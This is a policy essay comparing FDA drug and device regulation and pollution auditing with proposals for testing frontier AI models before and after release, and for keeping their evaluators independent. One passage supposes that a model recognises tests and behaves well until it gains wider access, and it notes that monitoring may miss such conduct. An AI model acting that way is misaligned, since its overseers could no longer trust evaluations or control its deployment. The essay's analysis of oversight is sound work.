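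Reviewers can reduce both the delay and the temptation to accept a weak test by starting earlier. They usually can't know what a new medical device will look like before a company invents it, but they can often predict an AI ability from the trend in earlier models. If they published an acceptable test before any model had that ability, no developer would have to wait for one. Public money could pay for the test, or later applicants could repay part of what the first applicant spent.

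Later developers should be able to reuse the test method, but not the first applicant's results. In the invented example, each company after the first would still spend $10 million testing its own product but would save the $30 million it cost to develop the method. That is possible only if the method is public, and CAISSI no longer publishes its research.

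## What happens when a question is left open until after release?

If a reviewer runs out of time before answering a question about a model, the default rule determines who bears the consequences. Release puts the risk on users and the public, while delay means that the developer loses sales and would-be users go without the model. A limited release, in which only some customers get the model at first, divides the burden between these groups.

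Suppose a model would earn its developer $10 million a week in full use, but has a 10% chance of having a fault that would do $200 million of harm a week to other people. Finding out in the laboratory whether it has the fault would take ten weeks. These figures are invented and leave out any benefit to users beyond the price they pay.

| Default rule | Developer's sales over ten weeks | Expected harm to others |
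|---|---|---|
| Full release | $100 million | $200 million |
| Delay | None | None |
| Release to 5% of users | $5 million | $10 million |

The limited release is slightly worse than delay if we count only its sales and expected harm, because the harm is greater. But it becomes the best of the three options if watching the first users would settle the question even one week sooner than the laboratory could. The developer would then have a 90% chance of starting full sales a week earlier, which is worth $9 million on average. Most of the limited release's value comes from what people learn, as in Guerreiro and colleagues' two-stage rule.

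The default rule also affects how quickly the question gets answered. Like the makers of older drugs after 1962, a developer that can keep selling while the question is open has less reason to hurry, especially if the answer might force it to stop selling.

### Selling drugs on early evidence

Since 1992, American drug regulation has had a formal way to leave a question open until after a drug goes on sale. Under accelerated approval, which grew out of the HIV crisis, a company can sell a drug for a serious condition after showing that it improves a surrogate endpoint, such as tumour size, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a trial to confirm that patients benefit. The FDA grants full approval if the trial confirms the benefit and can withdraw approval if it does not.

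*Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a 2022 report by the inspector general of the US health department, counted 278 accelerated approvals up to the end of 2021. Companies had yet to finish the required confirmatory trials for 104 of them, and 35 of those 104 had at least one trial past its original completion date. Four had trials that were between five and nearly twelve years late. Medical Economics reported that common reasons for delay were changes in the standard treatment for a disease and changes in who owned the drug.

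These figures show that a substantial minority of companies kept selling a drug after the date by which they had agreed to confirm that it worked. They do not measure how often companies finish on time, because some completed trials may also have been late.

Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurance programmes, spent more than $18 billion from 2018 to 2021 on the 18 drugs with overdue trials. That is an average of about $250 million per drug per year, five times Moore and colleagues' estimate of the median cost of all the pivotal trials for a new drug. Taxpayers were paying far more to use these drugs than it would normally cost to find out whether they worked. The money was not necessarily wasted, since some of the drugs may work, and some of the spending came before the trials were late.

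Patients have also gained a great deal from accelerated approval. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) cites an estimate that early access to cancer drugs had given 911,000 patients a total of 263,000 extra years of life by 2022. That averages about three and a half months each, though some patients will have gained years and others nothing. Merck says its cancer drug Keytruda reached patients about three years sooner than it otherwise would have. Making every company wait for the final trial would have avoided some useless treatments, but the patients who benefited from early access would have lost that extra time.

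### What changed after 2022

The most controversial accelerated approval was for Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug that initially cost $56,000 a year. The FDA's advisers voted against full approval, but in 2021 the agency gave the drug accelerated approval. Three of the advisers resigned. Medicare then made payment for Aduhelm and similar drugs conditional on the collection of more evidence. It was unusual for a public insurer to demand clinical data that the regulator had not required.

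In late 2022 Congress gave the FDA the power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. The same law created a faster procedure for withdrawing drugs and made companies report on their trials every 180 days instead of once a year. Starting the trial early helps because once doctors can prescribe the drug, patients have less reason to join a trial where they might get a placebo. Kaltenboeck and colleagues found that insurers welcomed this change and that drug makers largely agreed.

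The record has improved, but not all of the improvement is due to the law. The FDA withdrew six accelerated approvals for cancer uses between 1999 and 2021 and has withdrawn 25 since, in a campaign that began before the law passed. For cancer drugs, the average time from accelerated to full approval fell from 4.3 years in 1992–2013 to 2.3 years in 2014–2024, and the average time to withdrawal fell from 9.5 years to 3.2. If those periods refer to the year of accelerated approval, the averages overstate the improvement, because they leave out the slowest recent cases, which have not finished yet.

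Companies usually give up a failed drug when the FDA asks them to. Only three have contested a withdrawal:

| Drug | Use | Time from FDA proposal to withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Avastin | Breast cancer | 11 months |
| Makena | Preventing premature birth | 30 months |
| Pepaxto | Multiple myeloma, a blood cancer | 7 months |

The FDA used its new powers only for Pepaxto. One case is too few to show how much time those powers save, especially since Avastin took only four months longer under the old procedure.

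The 2022 law did not solve the problem of regulators being unwilling to act. In 2016 the FDA approved Exondys 51, Sarepta Therapeutics' drug for a fatal muscle-wasting disease, because it raised levels of a missing protein. The protein reached less than 1% of its normal level, and key FDA staff thought a benefit was reasonably likely only at 10% or more. Sarepta missed its deadline for confirming that the drug worked, but still sells it. In November 2025 the company published trial results showing that two related drugs had not helped patients climb stairs significantly better than a placebo. It still plans to seek full approval for them.

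Full approval does not always settle the original question either. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite a study of cancer drugs that won accelerated approval in 2013–2017 because they delayed the growth of tumours. A third of those that later received full approval had not been shown to help patients live longer or better. Some of the trials may have missed a benefit because they were too small or because patients in the comparison group were allowed to switch to the new drug. But a promise to do a study later does little to settle the question if the regulator has not said what the study has to show.

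### Studies of medical devices already on sale

The FDA can also order a device maker to collect data after sale, under Section 522. *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (Coleman and Pencina, 2025) reports that the agency considers this power limited and lacks the resources to use it much more widely. Until 2019, another FDA programme kept many reports of harm from devices out of public view, so hospitals could not learn from them. Monitoring after sale therefore costs money too, and it may not protect anyone if the regulator cannot afford to check the results or keeps them secret.

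These limits matter more now that the FDA is considering relying more on monitoring for medical devices that use generative AI, which produces text or images. It published a discussion paper on these devices in August 2026. According to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors*, the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* says the discussion paper is neither guidance nor a change of policy. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's briefing, says formal policy could be months or years away.

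The case for the trade is that nobody can test every question a user might ask such a device, and the same question can produce different answers. The FDA suggests treating the device somewhat like a trainee doctor. It would first take a kind of exam, using reusable benchmarks, and the maker would then test it in conditions closer to real care. One option is "shadow deployment", in which the device handles real cases but its answers do not affect patients' treatment. After sale, the maker might repeat the benchmarks, have clinicians check samples of the device's output, and watch for declining performance.

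Many of these devices will run on another company's general-purpose model. The FDA would still expect the device maker to evaluate the finished product. The model's developer could volunteer information to the FDA in a confidential file, which device makers could cite with permission. Device makers then wouldn't each have to find out the same facts about the model, but they would still pay most of the cost, even though they didn't build the model and may not know when it changes.

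The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and the advice varied widely. Much of the disagreement is about who should do the monitoring. Groups representing doctors and hospitals want developers to be responsible for safety and performance because, they argue, developers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). Hospitals had already told the FDA, in response to an earlier request, that they faced infrastructure and resource barriers, as 24x7 reported. They wanted monitoring to focus on riskier devices.

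Businesses worry more about having to do too much. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) asks for evidence requirements that rise gradually with risk. The Chamber fears that sharp boundaries between categories would lead companies to design products around the boundaries instead of the danger. The device makers' trade group AdvaMed told the FDA, in response to the earlier request, that prescriptive new monitoring rules could harm safety and innovation, according to MedTech Dive.

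Others doubt that the FDA will accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for monitoring afterward. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out that existing guidance already lets the agency accept data collected after sale to settle remaining questions about a device's effectiveness, but that it has been reluctant to do so. Lenz adds that some of the monitoring ideas may need new legal powers. Without them, the FDA could accept that uncertainty and then be unable to enforce the monitoring.

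Coleman and Pencina suggest a cheaper form of monitoring. For some devices, hospitals would rerun the maker's original tests at intervals that grow longer if the results stay stable. For others, software would search hospital records for errors and pool the findings across hospitals. Participation would be voluntary. Coleman and Pencina expect fear of lawsuits and reputational damage to lead makers to join, but a maker that suspects its device is faulty may prefer not to have the evidence.

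The FDA has not yet authorised any device that uses generative AI, and one lawyer told MedTech Dive that companies do not want to be the test case. A pilot programme called TEMPO allows a form of limited release, in which selected companies collect data from real patients without first getting the FDA's authorisation. One of them, Limbic, provides therapy by telephone through an AI voice agent.

### What limited use can show about a general AI model

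Limited release works best for catching faults that are frequent, visible and repairable. If an AI agent sometimes deletes the wrong file, its first few thousand users will probably notice, and the developer can fix it before millions rely on the agent. Limited release can also show whether a high benchmark score translates into useful work, because users bring their own messy tasks.

Rare faults are much harder to find this way. If a model completes a million tasks without a serious failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its serious failure rate is about three per million tasks. At a billion tasks a month, that would allow about 3,000 failures. This may be tolerable if each failure delays someone by an afternoon, but not if each one could shut down a hospital's computers.

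Limited use can also help with models that recognise tests. Reviewers can compare what a model did in the laboratory with what it does for customers, where there may be no test to recognise. A developer could get some of this evidence without exposing anyone to the risk by running a new model on copies of real tasks without letting it act on the results, as in the shadow deployment of a medical device. But a model with strong covert abilities might behave well until it had wider access, and the comparison depends on monitoring that is good enough to catch bad behaviour. METR's doubts about Anthropic's monitoring suggest that reviewers should not assume it is good enough.

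The choice of first users limits what anyone can learn. Project Glasswing could show how good Mythos was at finding vulnerabilities, and it gave the selected organisations time to fix them. But the project was designed to keep criminals out, so nobody could learn from it how many of them would use the model once they had access, or how well safeguards would work against them.

Waiting until after release to find out whether a model helps people build biological weapons is unacceptable, even if it would eventually give an answer. A single successful attack could kill a great many people, and investigators might never learn which model had helped. The evidence has to come from safer substitutes before release, such as uplift trials. If those cannot rule out a serious danger, the remaining options are to delay the model or restrict what it will do.

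Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot withdraw the model or see how people use it. Users can run the model on their own computers and remove its safeguards. A promise to investigate later is therefore worth much less for an open model than for one that runs on the developer's servers. The developer could still offer the model on its own servers first and publish the weights after a period of monitoring. Monitoring would reveal ordinary faults but little about how people might misuse the model without its safeguards, so reviewers would need to test a version without them before the weights came out. Much of the burden of the delay would fall on researchers and small companies that depend on open models.

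### Making a promise to test later binding

The simplest protection is to make the developer start the study before release. A regulator could require a written plan, the funding and a named team already at work, much as the FDA can now require a trial to be under way before approval. The leading AI developers could afford this, but it can be hard on small companies. Stealth BioTherapeutics, which makes a drug for a disease with fewer than 150 living American patients, had planned to fund its confirmatory trials by selling a voucher for faster FDA review that it would receive on approval, so it could not easily pay for a trial before then.

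A deadline needs a penalty to be effective. An interview in the managed care journal AJMC (2025) raised the possibility of paying less for drugs with unconfirmed benefits or charging companies whose trials are late. A bond would work similarly. The developer would deposit money before release and lose the money if it missed the deadline.

The right size for a bond depends on how much the developer gains from delay. Let *π* be its monthly profit from the model and *q* the chance that the study will force it to stop selling. Each month of delay is then worth about *qπ* to the developer, or $20 million if the monthly profit is $50 million and the chance is 40%. A single bond of $100 million would not deter a developer that expected to delay by more than five months, and once the developer had forfeited the bond, it would have no further reason to hurry. A charge of more than $20 million for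 each month of delay would keep further delay unprofitable.

The developer knows more than the regulator about *q*. A company with serious doubts about its model has the most to gain from delay, so it needs the largest penalty, but it also has a strong incentive to hide those doubts.

Automatic withdrawal avoids this problem. Permission to sell the model would expire on a fixed date unless the developer had delivered the evidence. A developer that missed the deadline would lose its whole monthly profit *π*, which is at least *qπ* however likely the study is to go badly. Its model would also be off the market while it argued its case, whereas Makena stayed on sale during 30 months of argument.

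But a regulator may be unwilling to let the permission expire. In 2025 several patients died after taking Elevidys, Sarepta's gene therapy, and the FDA demanded that the company stop shipping it. Parents of children with the disease campaigned to get it back, and the agency relented for patients who could still walk. A widely used AI model would have far more customers, and the weeks when Anthropic's Fable was offline showed how disruptive a sudden shutdown can be. If developers expect the regulator to back down, they will not fear automatic withdrawal.

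A gradual version would be easier to enforce. After the first missed deadline, the developer could lose the right to sign up new customers, and existing customers could then have a few months to move to another model. The regulator could also use a forfeited bond to have an independent evaluator finish the study, so a late developer would pay for the answer even if it no longer wanted one.

An AI developer may replace its model before the study is finished, a further problem that drugs mostly do not have. Half of the accelerated drug approvals from 1992 to 2021 became full approvals, after a median of 3.2 years, but a developer may replace its model within months. It could then abandon the study because nobody uses the old model, and release the new one with the same question open. To prevent this, the developer's duty to answer the question would have to carry over to the new model. The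 developer could not fully release that model until it had either finished the study or shown that an equivalent test of the new model answered the question.

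## Can reviewers paid by developers stay independent?

Any rule about testing needs reviewers who are willing to give developers bad news, but reviewers who depend on developers' money have a reason to soften it. American drug companies have helped fund their regulator, the FDA, since 1992. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories hired the auditors who measured their pollution, and this arrangement worked far worse. One likely reason is that a factory could replace its auditor, whereas a drug company cannot choose another regulator.

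### How drug companies pay the FDA

By the late 1980s the FDA had more applications than it could handle with its funding from Congress. The average review of a new drug took 29 months, according to *Yale experts urge reforming* (Hayes, 2025), a news report on an article by Therese Ziaks and colleagues at Yale. In 1992 the Prescription Drug User Fee Act let the agency charge companies, and in return the agency promised to meet deadlines.

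American Action Forum's *Primer* describes two main fees. A company pays an application fee when it applies to sell a new drug and the application needs clinical data, and an annual fee for the prescription drugs it already sells. Eglovitch (2025) reported in *Makary suggests lower PDUFA fees as reauthorization process begins* that the application fee was $4.3 million in fiscal 2025 and the annual fee was just over $400,000. The application fee is about 9% of Moore and colleagues' median estimate of the cost of a drug's pivotal trials, so a company pays much more to produce the evidence than to have the FDA review it. The company owes the application fee whether or not the FDA approves the drug.

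The FDA can collect fees only if Congress keeps its own funding above a set level, a rule meant to stop fees from replacing taxpayers' money. Even so, the fees' share of the drug review programme's funding rose from 7% in 1993 to 78% in 2024, while the programme grew from $135 million in 1992 to $1.7 billion. Those figures imply that, without adjusting for inflation, taxpayers' yearly contribution roughly tripled, from about $125 million to $375 million, and fees rose from about $10 million to $1.3 billion. The rule preserved the taxpayers' contribution, but companies paid for most of the growth. Fees of all kinds, including those that device makers have paid since 2002, now provide about half of the whole agency's budget.

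Congress has to renew the drug fees every five years. Before each renewal, the FDA and the industry negotiate a "commitment letter", normally in private. The letter sets review deadlines, rules for meetings with companies, and plans for hiring and computer systems. The law calls for monthly meetings with patient and consumer groups, but Ziaks and colleagues counted only six in the more than a year it took to negotiate the current agreement. Companies as a group therefore have a large say in how the agency works, although no single company can punish the FDA for a rejection by withholding its fee.

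Reviews are much faster than they were. Hayes puts current review times at 12 months for standard applications and six for priority ones. The fees paid for more reviewers at the same time as the deadlines made the agency accountable for delays, so it is hard to separate their effects.

### Approvals just before a deadline

A reviewer who is short of time may approve a drug despite doubts that another month's work could have settled. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) looked for signs of this in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* and found that the fee law's deadlines had led the FDA to bunch its decisions in the weeks just before each deadline. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving the FDA's most serious type of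 warning.

Very few drugs are withdrawn, so these estimates are imprecise. The plausible range for withdrawals ran from 1.3 to 27.8 times the odds. FDA staff replied that the data contained errors and that the associations were not statistically significant in the agency's own records. Carpenter and colleagues corrected the data and maintained that the pattern held. Carpenter and a different team found it again in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), which also used evidence from FDA advisory committees to suggest that deadlines cut short the last stage of deliberation.

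Difficult drugs might also take longer to review and so be decided close to the deadline, and they could have more safety problems even if nobody rushed. Difficulty alone would not make approvals bunch at a date set by law, so the bunching makes this explanation less convincing, but it doesn't rule it out.

Faster reviews also helped patients. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated that earlier access to drugs under the fee law had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that no more than about 56,000 years were lost to drugs that the FDA approved in that period and later withdrew. The programme as a whole may therefore have done more good than harm, even if the deadlines made some decisions worse.

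None of this shows that reviewers favoured companies because companies paid. A taxpayer-funded agency with the same deadlines might have made the same mistakes. The fees matter indirectly, because they bring the industry into the FDA's discussions about deadlines. AI reviewers already work under tighter deadlines. METR had ten business days to assess one aspect of Mythos 5.1. A developer can also end a review by releasing its model, without needing to influence the reviewer's conclusion.

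### The dispute over renewal in 2027

The FDA's authority to collect user fees from drug companies expires on 1 October 2027, and the agency must send Congress its final recommendations for renewal by 15 January. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, has spoken out against user fees. The federal Make America Healthy Again (MAHA) Commission proposed ending them over concerns about "corporate capture", in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. Marty Makary, then FDA commissioner, took a milder position in July 2025, saying lower fees would help small companies and individual inventors. The two main industry groups praised the fee programme.

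The practical objection to ending the fees is strong. National Law Review's *The Cost of Free* (2025), a law firm's commentary, points out that the commission did not say what would replace the money. Fewer reviewers would mean slower approvals and less advice to companies on how to design their trials. The article's defence of the FDA's independence is weaker. It describes fees as "shared responsibility", because public money pays for much of the basic research that companies turn into drugs. That may be a good reason to charge companies, but it does not show whether the agency goes easy on them.

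Ziaks and colleagues would keep the fees but make the negotiations more open. They suggest including public representatives in the talks with industry and publishing the FDA's answers to comments on the draft agreement. They accept that this could slow the talks, though private negotiations have had delays too.

Drug companies have good reason to want a well-staffed FDA, because they cannot sell a new drug until the agency finishes reviewing it. If the fees lapsed, the queue would lengthen and the companies would suffer. The agency and the industry depend on each other, which probably explains why the industry keeps agreeing to pay. A voluntary system of AI review would lack this mutual dependence. Developers could release their models whether or not the agency had the staff to examine them, so they might prefer a small agency.

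If five AI developers each submitted four models a year for review and paid the FDA's 2025 application fee for each, they would pay $86 million, more than eight times the annual budget of the US government's AI testing centre. But each developer would provide a fifth of the money, so one that threatened to stop submitting models, or lobbied against renewing the fee, would have far more influence than any one of the FDA's many applicants. A fixed charge on every large developer would be safer than a charge per review, because the agency would lose no money if a developer submitted fewer models in protest.

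Publicly funded reviewers face other pressures. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies and exposed them to more partisan influence. An agency's leaders can also overrule its experts for reasons unconnected with fees. Eglovitch writes that some FDA staff who reviewed the gene therapy Elevidys wanted to reject it, and that the head of the responsible centre reportedly overruled them.

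### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Evaluators outside government are easier to replace than an agency. The best evidence on how this affects their honesty comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), which reports an experiment by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues. Gujarat required certain factories to have regular environmental audits, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator to randomly move about half of 473 factories to a different system for two years.

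Under the new system, each factory got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a flat fee from a central pool instead of negotiating payment with the factory. Other technicians then repeated the measurements at a random sample of the factories. In the second year, auditors could also earn more by being accurate.

Under the old system, a suspicious number of readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, such as soot and dust, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more honest under the new one, which suggests that the improvement came from the change in incentives rather than from selecting better auditors.

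Factories under the new system also reduced their pollution, by a modest average of 0.21 standard deviations. The reductions came mainly from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator once it knew how much they polluted.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, the central pool, the repeat measurements or the bonus for accuracy. Moving the money into a pool without the other changes might achieve much less.

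Repeating a measurement is also easier at a factory than with an AI model. A second technician can put a probe in the same chimney and get roughly the right answer. If a second AI evaluator reran the first one's tests, that would reveal careless work or false reporting, but both would miss any danger the tests cannot detect. Giving evaluators a model with a planted fault would be a better check, though it would show only how well they find the kinds of faults someone thought to plant.

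Random assignment also gives less protection when few evaluators are qualified to do the review. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates that only a few hundred people work full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI at specialised non-profits and government-backed institutes. Many of these organisations specialise further, as Apollo Research does in deception by models and SecureBio in biological risks. If only two evaluators can competently test for biological uplift, choosing between them at random gives little protection, because a developer could try to stay on good terms with both.

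### What a strict report costs the evaluator

A simple calculation shows why several of the current proposals offer less independence than they appear to. Let *V* be the profit an evaluator expects from future work for a developer, and *d* the amount by which a harsh report raises the chance of losing that work. Let *c* be the chance that somebody later exposes a report that was too lenient, and *L* what the exposure would cost the evaluator. An evaluator that cared only about money would go easy on the developer if

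*dV* > *cL*

Suppose future work from a developer is worth $10 million to an evaluator, and a harsh report makes the evaluator 40 percentage points more likely to lose it. Writing a harsh but honest report then costs the evaluator $4 million on average. If being caught softening the report would cost it $20 million, perhaps because it would lose its licence, the evaluator has a financial reason to be honest only if the chance of being caught is more than 20%.

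A common safeguard forbids developers from tying an evaluator's pay to the result. This prevents a bonus for a favourable report, but it leaves *d* unchanged because the developer can still hire someone else next year. Gujarat's new system brought *d* close to zero by no longer letting factories choose their auditors, and raised *c* by repeating the measurements.

*V* can be access instead of money. Brundage and colleagues point out that evaluators depend on developers for access to future models, and so may feel pressure to soften a conclusion or leave something out. METR refuses payment from developers, though it accepts free computing credits. It would still lose much of its influence if the leading developers stopped giving it access, so compulsory access would help even an evaluator that takes no money.

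Reviewers can have ties to developers beyond payment and access. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) note in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that many assessors may come from AI companies and hold shares they cannot yet sell. Others may hope for a job at a company they assess. Brundage and colleagues therefore want evaluators to disclose their financial relationships and to observe a waiting period when they move between a developer and an auditor, in either direction.

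### Laws that let developers choose

California's governor signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January, according to Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until the start of 2028 to decide how it will designate independent verification organizations. Applicants will have to describe their qualifications, their methods and how they handle conflicts of interest. The agency will also write procedures for suspending verifiers, on grounds such as a conflict of interest or a misleading audit report.

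A developer may then hire a designated verifier at "reasonable market rates", as long as neither the payment nor its amount depends on the result. Each verifier has to tell the state every year about any change in its funding that affects its independence. But developers don't have to hire a verifier, and those that do can choose which one.

The law gives developers one reason to take part. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a recognised standard is relevant evidence, though it does not settle the case. An earlier version would have shielded certified developers from liability, according to the Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. The weaker incentive is probably better, because a full shield would have made a favourable report much more valuable to developers and so increased the pressure on verifiers to provide one.

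From 2028, Illinois will require any frontier model developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an outside auditor every year. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill, SB 315, on 6 July, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and bars the auditor's pay from depending on the result. The developer must publish the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it, with redactions for trade secrets and security.

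The auditor checks whether the developer has met the law's requirements, which include following the safety framework the developer wrote. A developer with an undemanding framework could therefore pass easily. The penalty for skipping the audit is also small, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the first fine would be at most 0.2% of a year's sales. If a thorough audit cost several million dollars, a developer that cared only about the fine would save money by skipping it, although it would have to explain itself to customers and the public.

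Illinois will also charge large developers for administering the law. From 2027, each must pay an equal or proportionate ("pro rata") share of the responsible agency's expected costs, plus any shortfall from earlier years. This resembles a user fee, but the Act does not require the agency to negotiate its performance goals with the companies that pay, and no company can reduce its bill by submitting fewer models.

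The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, combines both kinds of review. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July with four colleagues from both parties. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) describes it as part of the Great American AI Act framework. The House referred it to two committees the same day, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no later action.

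The bill would work in two layers, according to the text of US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026):

1. A "large" developer would hire an auditor every year to check that it had followed its own framework. The limits on payment are the same as in Illinois. This layer would cover developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years.
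2. A "very large" developer would also retain a federally licensed verification organization, which would judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough. The thresholds here are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. The verifier would report at least every six months.

The second layer has better protections than the state laws. The verifier would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not suppress it. The government could order an extra assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings, much like the repeat measurements in Gujarat. It would also have to revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier had approved turned out not to be safe enough. The exception would be if the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice, which would give verifiers a reason to report problems.

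Two provisions work against this. The very large developers would still select their own verifiers, so a strict verifier could lose a client. The bill would also protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. Without that protection, few organisations might risk assessing a model that could cause billions of dollars of damage. But the protection makes *L* smaller, so the threat of losing a licence would have to be the main deterrent to lax reviews.

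The bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on how independent the verifiers are from the AI industry. The reports could lead to a better law, but they would not stop developers from choosing lenient verifiers in the meantime.

### Taking the choice away

The Federation of American Scientists proposes a new federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, assign one to each audit, and support them with fees from developers that opt in. Developers would still pay, but they could not drop an auditor for being strict, and auditors would not have to win business from the companies they audit.

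The weak point of a clearinghouse is that developers could stay out. A developer that suspected its model was dangerous would have the most to gain from avoiding an auditor it could not choose. Polinsky and Shavell's analysis suggests that outsiders might take its absence as a bad sign, but only if they had no other explanation for it. The developer could say that the fee was too high or that an audit would put its trade secrets at risk. Developers would lose much more by staying out if government buyers, insurers or large customers insisted on a clearinghouse audit.

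The federation's own worry about political influence also applies to the clearinghouse. The clearinghouse would put the auditing firms under direct government oversight, and an administration that wanted to help or punish a developer could try to influence which auditor that developer was assigned. Assigning auditors at random from a published list would make this harder.

Koivula and Tlaie propose a private arrangement in which leading AI companies would pay into a pooled fund run by an independent non-profit, which would choose and pay the assessors. The Frontier Model Forum, which helped fund the Active Site trial, could provide the first money. Assessors would rotate after a set period to avoid growing too close to one company, and would have a protected way to report interference.

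Each company might, for example, contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. A company spending $19 billion would pay about $10 million, and one spending $100 billion would pay $50 million. Koivula and Tlaie say these amounts are in the same range as the average audit fees of large listed American companies. Because the payment is a fixed share of spending, the fund would grow with the industry without a new negotiation.

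A developer that rents its computers from a cloud provider may have little capital spending, even if it trains very large models. The formula would be fairer if it used total spending on computing, whether the developer owned or rented the computers.

A larger problem is that, if contributions are voluntary, a developer that dislikes an assessment can threaten to stop paying into the fund, even though it cannot dismiss the assessor. With only a handful of contributors, the fund would have to take this threat seriously. A legal duty to contribute would remove the threat. Koivula and Tlaie themselves argue that funding is not enough without professional standards and secure access to models.

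Their model for such an institution is the German TÜV. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 business owners formed an association to inspect and insure boilers. Insuring the boilers gives the inspectors a different reason to be careful, because their association pays for the explosions they fail to prevent.

### Making an insurer pay for mistakes

The Institute for Law and AI would rely on insurers instead of licensed verifiers. Developers would have to carry liability insurance, so an insurer would examine a developer's models and safety practices before deciding whether to cover it and at what price. An insurer that was too lenient would charge too little and lose its own money when something went wrong. A verifier that was too lenient might lose only its reputation, and the FRONTIER Act would protect it from most lawsuits.

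An insurer also wants to win customers, which gives it some reason to be lenient. But each customer brings a potential claim as well as a premium, so the insurer gains nothing by attracting developers whose risks it has badly underestimated. This check on leniency is weaker for catastrophes, because an insurer can collect premiums for years before a rare disaster happens, and others bear any costs that exceed its capital.

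Insurers may also know too little to do the job. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that insurers cannot see which models their customers use, how the customers govern them, or whether claimed safeguards exist, so they cannot set prices that reflect the risk. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers had not developed a way to verify their customers' security.

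Part of that objection concerns the many businesses that use AI. An insurer covering only a few developers could demand access to their models as a condition of cover. But as METR described in October, the available methods cannot confidently rule out misalignment. An insurer that cannot estimate a risk may refuse to cover it, and if the law required insurance, that refusal would amount to a ban on the model.

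Trout (2024) proposes a government scheme that would prevent companies from shopping around for a cheaper insurer. Developers above a certain threshold of computing power would have to take part and pay the government a fee for every training run. The fee would be set according to risk, based on the computing power used, adjusted for how effective it is. But a fee based mainly on computing power would not fall when a developer tested its model more thoroughly, so it would do little by itself to encourage testing.

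Some people who recommend insurance have a financial interest in it. By January 2026 Trout worked for the AI Underwriting Company, the insurer that has also given money to AVERI, and had co-written *Frontier AI Auditing* with Brundage and many others. The paper says payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention because it rewards accuracy more than pleasing the client. It does not recommend any payment model, saying there is too little evidence about which would work.

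### Whether the money reaches evaluation science

An honest auditor with poor methods can still miss a dangerous fault. Most of these arrangements pay for tests of specific models or for checks on a developer's procedures, and leave the auditor to rely on existing methods.

| Arrangement | Main source of money | What it mainly pays for | Provision for evaluation science |
|---|---|---|---|
| US drug user fees | Fees on applications and products | Reviewers, meetings with companies, computer systems, safety monitoring | Some, when the FDA and industry agree on it |
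| SB 813 | Payments from firms that choose an assessment | Assessments | No money, but verifiers must give the state summaries of their methods |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers | Compliance audits and the agency's costs | None set aside |
| FRONTIER Act | Large and very large developers | Audits, assessments and a register of developers | None set aside from these payments, but verifiers must keep their methods up to date |
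| Clearinghouse | Opt-in fees | Accredited auditors | Possible, but not the main purpose |
| Pooled fund | A share of AI capital spending | Assessors | Possible, since the fund would maintain a list of approved methods |
| Required insurance | Premiums | Claims and the insurer's own assessments | Depends on the insurer's share of the market |
| Trout's government scheme | A fee per training run | Cover for disasters | Includes risk modelling and safety research |

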